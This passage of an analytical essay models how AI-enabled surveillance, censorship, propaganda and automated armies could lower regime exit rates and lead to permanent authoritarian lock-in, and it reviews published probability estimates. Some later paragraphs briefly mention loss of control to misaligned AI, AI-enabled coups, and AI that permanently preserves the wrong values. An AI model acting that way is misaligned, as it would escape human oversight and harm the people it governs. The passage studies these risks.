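Adding exit rates works only if the exits are unrelated, and history suggests they often aren't. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes ended in a typical year, according to Djuve and colleagues. In 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, about 20% did. A war or an economic collapse can anger the public, the army and the ruler's own party at once.

Suppose a crisis comes in 10% of years (the numbers here are invented). In 40% of crises, the crowds and the generals are each strong enough to remove the ruler on their own, and in the rest neither is. Each group could then remove the ruler in 4% of years. Adding the two rates gives 8%, but the true rate is 4%, because both groups are strong enough in the same crises. Surveillance that keeps the crowds at home doesn't lower this rate, since the generals remove the ruler anyway.

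The result reverses if the ruler falls only when crowds and soldiers act together, as they did in Petrograd in 1917. Either surveillance or an obedient automated army would then be enough to save the ruler, and using both would give no further protection.

Closing one exit can also push people towards another. Officers who might have waited for a popular revolt may plan a coup if they see that none is coming. In the four-exit model, eliminating revolt lowers the total rate from 6% to 4%. If extra coups offset half of that reduction, the rate would fall only to 5%.

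How well a tool protects a regime in ordinary years can be a poor guide to how well it works in a crisis. Suppose a regime has a 2% chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 42% chance in a crisis year, and one year in ten is a crisis, so the average chance is 6% a year. Halving the risk in ordinary years raises the regime's expected duration from 17 years to about 20, while halving the risk in crises raises it to about 26. Censorship software seems to work worst in crises, so tests in ordinary years may make it look more useful than it is.

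### How the mechanisms affect one another

Surveillance data could make propaganda more effective. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were only slightly more persuasive when they had personal information about the listener, but such information might help more in choosing whom to approach. A government that knows who has just stopped attending party meetings could concentrate on those people rather than on committed supporters.

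Censorship can help propaganda by removing rival messages, but it can also make prediction less accurate by leading people to stop writing what they think. Deleting posts does little harm to prediction by itself, because a platform can hide a post from the public and still pass it to the police. If self-censorship cut the detection rate in the earlier policing example from 90% to 60%, the software would miss 400 of the 1,000 organisers instead of 100, with no fewer false alarms. A regime therefore has to trade off silencing people against gathering good intelligence.

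Automation would make rulers less dependent on popular consent. If machines reliably carried out orders to clear the streets, both revolt and defection would threaten the ruler less. Removing both threats would cut the rate in the model from 6% to 2%, and propaganda against revolt would not lower it further. The ruler might then spend less on persuading and pleasing people, so life under the regime could get worse even as protest became rarer.

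Automation could also let predictive policing work without officials to check the flags. That would remove the limit set by officials' fatigue, but also the chance that one of them would quietly let someone go.

Other interactions affect how a bad society begins. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in risks, suggests in *Here Are The Pathways* that democratic erosion could make an AI-enabled coup easier to stage. Two developments that each pose a small risk to a country might therefore pose a much larger one together.

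### What data could separate the effects

Separate models are a reasonable start when mechanisms close different exits and don't depend on the same data. They can be better than one general model because exits have different causes. Djuve and colleagues found that low income strongly predicted that regimes would end in popular uprisings, while a mixture of democratic and autocratic institutions predicted coups and guided transformations. But separate models are misleading when one crisis opens several exits, or when one tool changes the information or incentives another depends on. They also give the wrong answer when governments adopt all the tools at once and a researcher credits the whole result to one of them.

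Each mechanism needs a different kind of evidence:

| Mechanism | Data that would help identify its effect |
|---|---|
| State surveillance | Protest counts from sources that police can't censor, in places that received the software at different times for reasons unrelated to unrest |
| Predictive policing | The later behaviour of people just above and just below the score at which police intervene |
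| Automated censorship | Deletion records from ordinary weeks and crises, together with private surveys of opinion |
| Automated propaganda | Randomised trials that repeat conversations for a year and include rival chatbots |
| Algorithmic management | Pay, union membership and political activity before and after similar workplaces adopt the software |
| Cognitive enhancement | Uptake by family income, and the adult outcomes of selected children and comparable unselected ones |
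| Replacing people | Records of refused orders and coup attempts in forces with different degrees of automation |

Measuring the final effect on regime survival is much harder. Suppose AI lowered the exit rate from 6% to 5%, as halving the risk of revolt does in the model. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 8,000 years of observations from regimes with the technology and another 8,000 from similar regimes without it. Geddes and colleagues' dataset, which covers 65 years of autocracy in every country with more than a million people, contains only 4,587 years of observations, so an effect this small could go undetected for generations. A fall from 6% to 2% might be detected fairly soon, because it would require only about 370 years of observations in each group.

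Differences between regimes can also look like entrenchment. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) uses split-population models, which separate whether a country is at risk of a coup from when one will come. Suppose half of all regimes have an annual exit rate of 10% and the other half 2%. After 20 years, about 85% of the survivors belong to the 2% group, so the average exit rate has fallen from 6% to about 3%, even though no regime's own rate has changed. If the survivors have also bought surveillance cameras by then, observers may wrongly attribute the fall to the cameras.

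### Is a permanent state inevitable?

A regime with an exit rate of 1% a year is stable by historical standards but far from permanent. Some future society might have no exit at all. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering such a state, entry becomes likely over a long enough period. With a yearly chance *q*, the probability of entering within *T* years is

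1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*.

If *q* is 0.1%, the probability is about 10% over a century, 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000.

This conclusion holds only if no society can leave the bad state. If societies enter it at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *h*, then in the long run they spend a share *q*/(*q* + *h*) of their time in it. With an entry rate of 0.1% and an exit rate of 1%, that share is about 9%.

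The entry rate may also change. It could jump when a new technology gives one group a large advantage, then fall as other people learn to defend themselves. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of ever entering would be only about 13%.

Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this. If permanent states are fairly likely today and later become very unlikely for good, something must be keeping them unlikely, such as a lasting ban or a durable balance of power, and that is already a form of stability. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that people will eventually settle some important features of society, but not that they will settle them badly. If societies had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a bad permanent state and a 0.3% chance of entering a good one, only a quarter would end up in the bad one.

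There may be no identifiable year when entrenchment begins either, if those in power use each period of stability to secure a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues add that such a group wouldn't need all the technology at the start, or even a settled view of what it wanted to preserve. The process is therefore easier to begin than the word "permanent" suggests, but opponents also have more time to interrupt it.

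### Published probability estimates

Few people have estimated the risk of stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or indefinitely. In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare arrives at about 0.3% by multiplying three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes such entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed. In the 80,000 Hours newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI*, he puts the chance at "much less than 1%" and notes that others have estimated it as high as 5%.

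Clare acknowledges how uncertain his three guesses are. Doubling them all raises the result to 2.5%, and halving them all lowers it to 0.04%. The 5% chance of success is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so it isn't a reason for complacency.

The higher figure, 5%, comes from Caplan, who repeated it in a post on Econlib (2008). It is his estimate of the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He too called it guesswork. The two estimates are closer than they look because they cover different periods. If Clare's 0.3% per century stayed constant, it would come to about 3% over a thousand years. They also describe different events, since Clare includes a regime that entrenches itself in one large country.

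Caplan's estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall over the next thousand years and rises to 25% if only one country remains. This fits the exit-rate model, where foreign defeat limits a regime that has closed every domestic exit. Caplan also considers cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality. His estimate falls to 3% with reproductive freedom but rises to 10% with extensive government regulation, so he thinks control of the technology matters more than its existence.

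No such regime has ever existed, so neither writer had data on how often they arise. Their estimates are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, but they can't show how much of the risk comes from, say, surveillance rather than automated armies.

### Other ways to divide the pathways

The seven mechanisms are categories of tools, while *Here Are The Pathways* categorizes the ways power ends up in the wrong hands. Its main categories are loss of control to misaligned AI, stable authoritarianism or totalitarianism, and long-term concentration of power. The routes within them include coups, war between great powers, democratic backsliding, and the growing wealth and political influence of AI companies. It treats surveillance as one tool a group might use in a coup.

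That scheme is better for finding ways to prevent a bad society from starting, which is its stated purpose. It also includes loss of control to AI, which the seven mechanisms mostly leave out because they concern what people do with the technology. It is less useful for asking why a regime survives, since a government that took power by coup and one that was elected might use the same cameras. A reader objected that the scheme missed the most important route, in which AI follows its instructions but permanently preserves the wrong values. The essay's writer agreed that this belonged on the list.

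Kulveit and colleagues divide gradual disempowerment into its effects on the economy, culture and the state, which makes it easier to see how job losses could weaken people's political influence. In a 2025 scenario summarised by Jedlička, Kasirzadeh groups the dangers as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Several of these overlap with the seven mechanisms, but the scenario ends with society collapsing rather than becoming entrenched. Surveillance can help a government survive, but it might also help bring one down by destroying trust.

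*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) starts from the kind of failure that sets events in motion, which may be misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a badly run organisation or competitive pressure. It does not combine these into a single probability, because the pathways overlap and nobody has measured how they depend on one another. Adding up separate estimates for the seven mechanisms here would have the same problem. A dictator who used surveillance to prevent a revolt and machines to replace disloyal soldiers would be one case of entrenchment, but the sum would count it twice.
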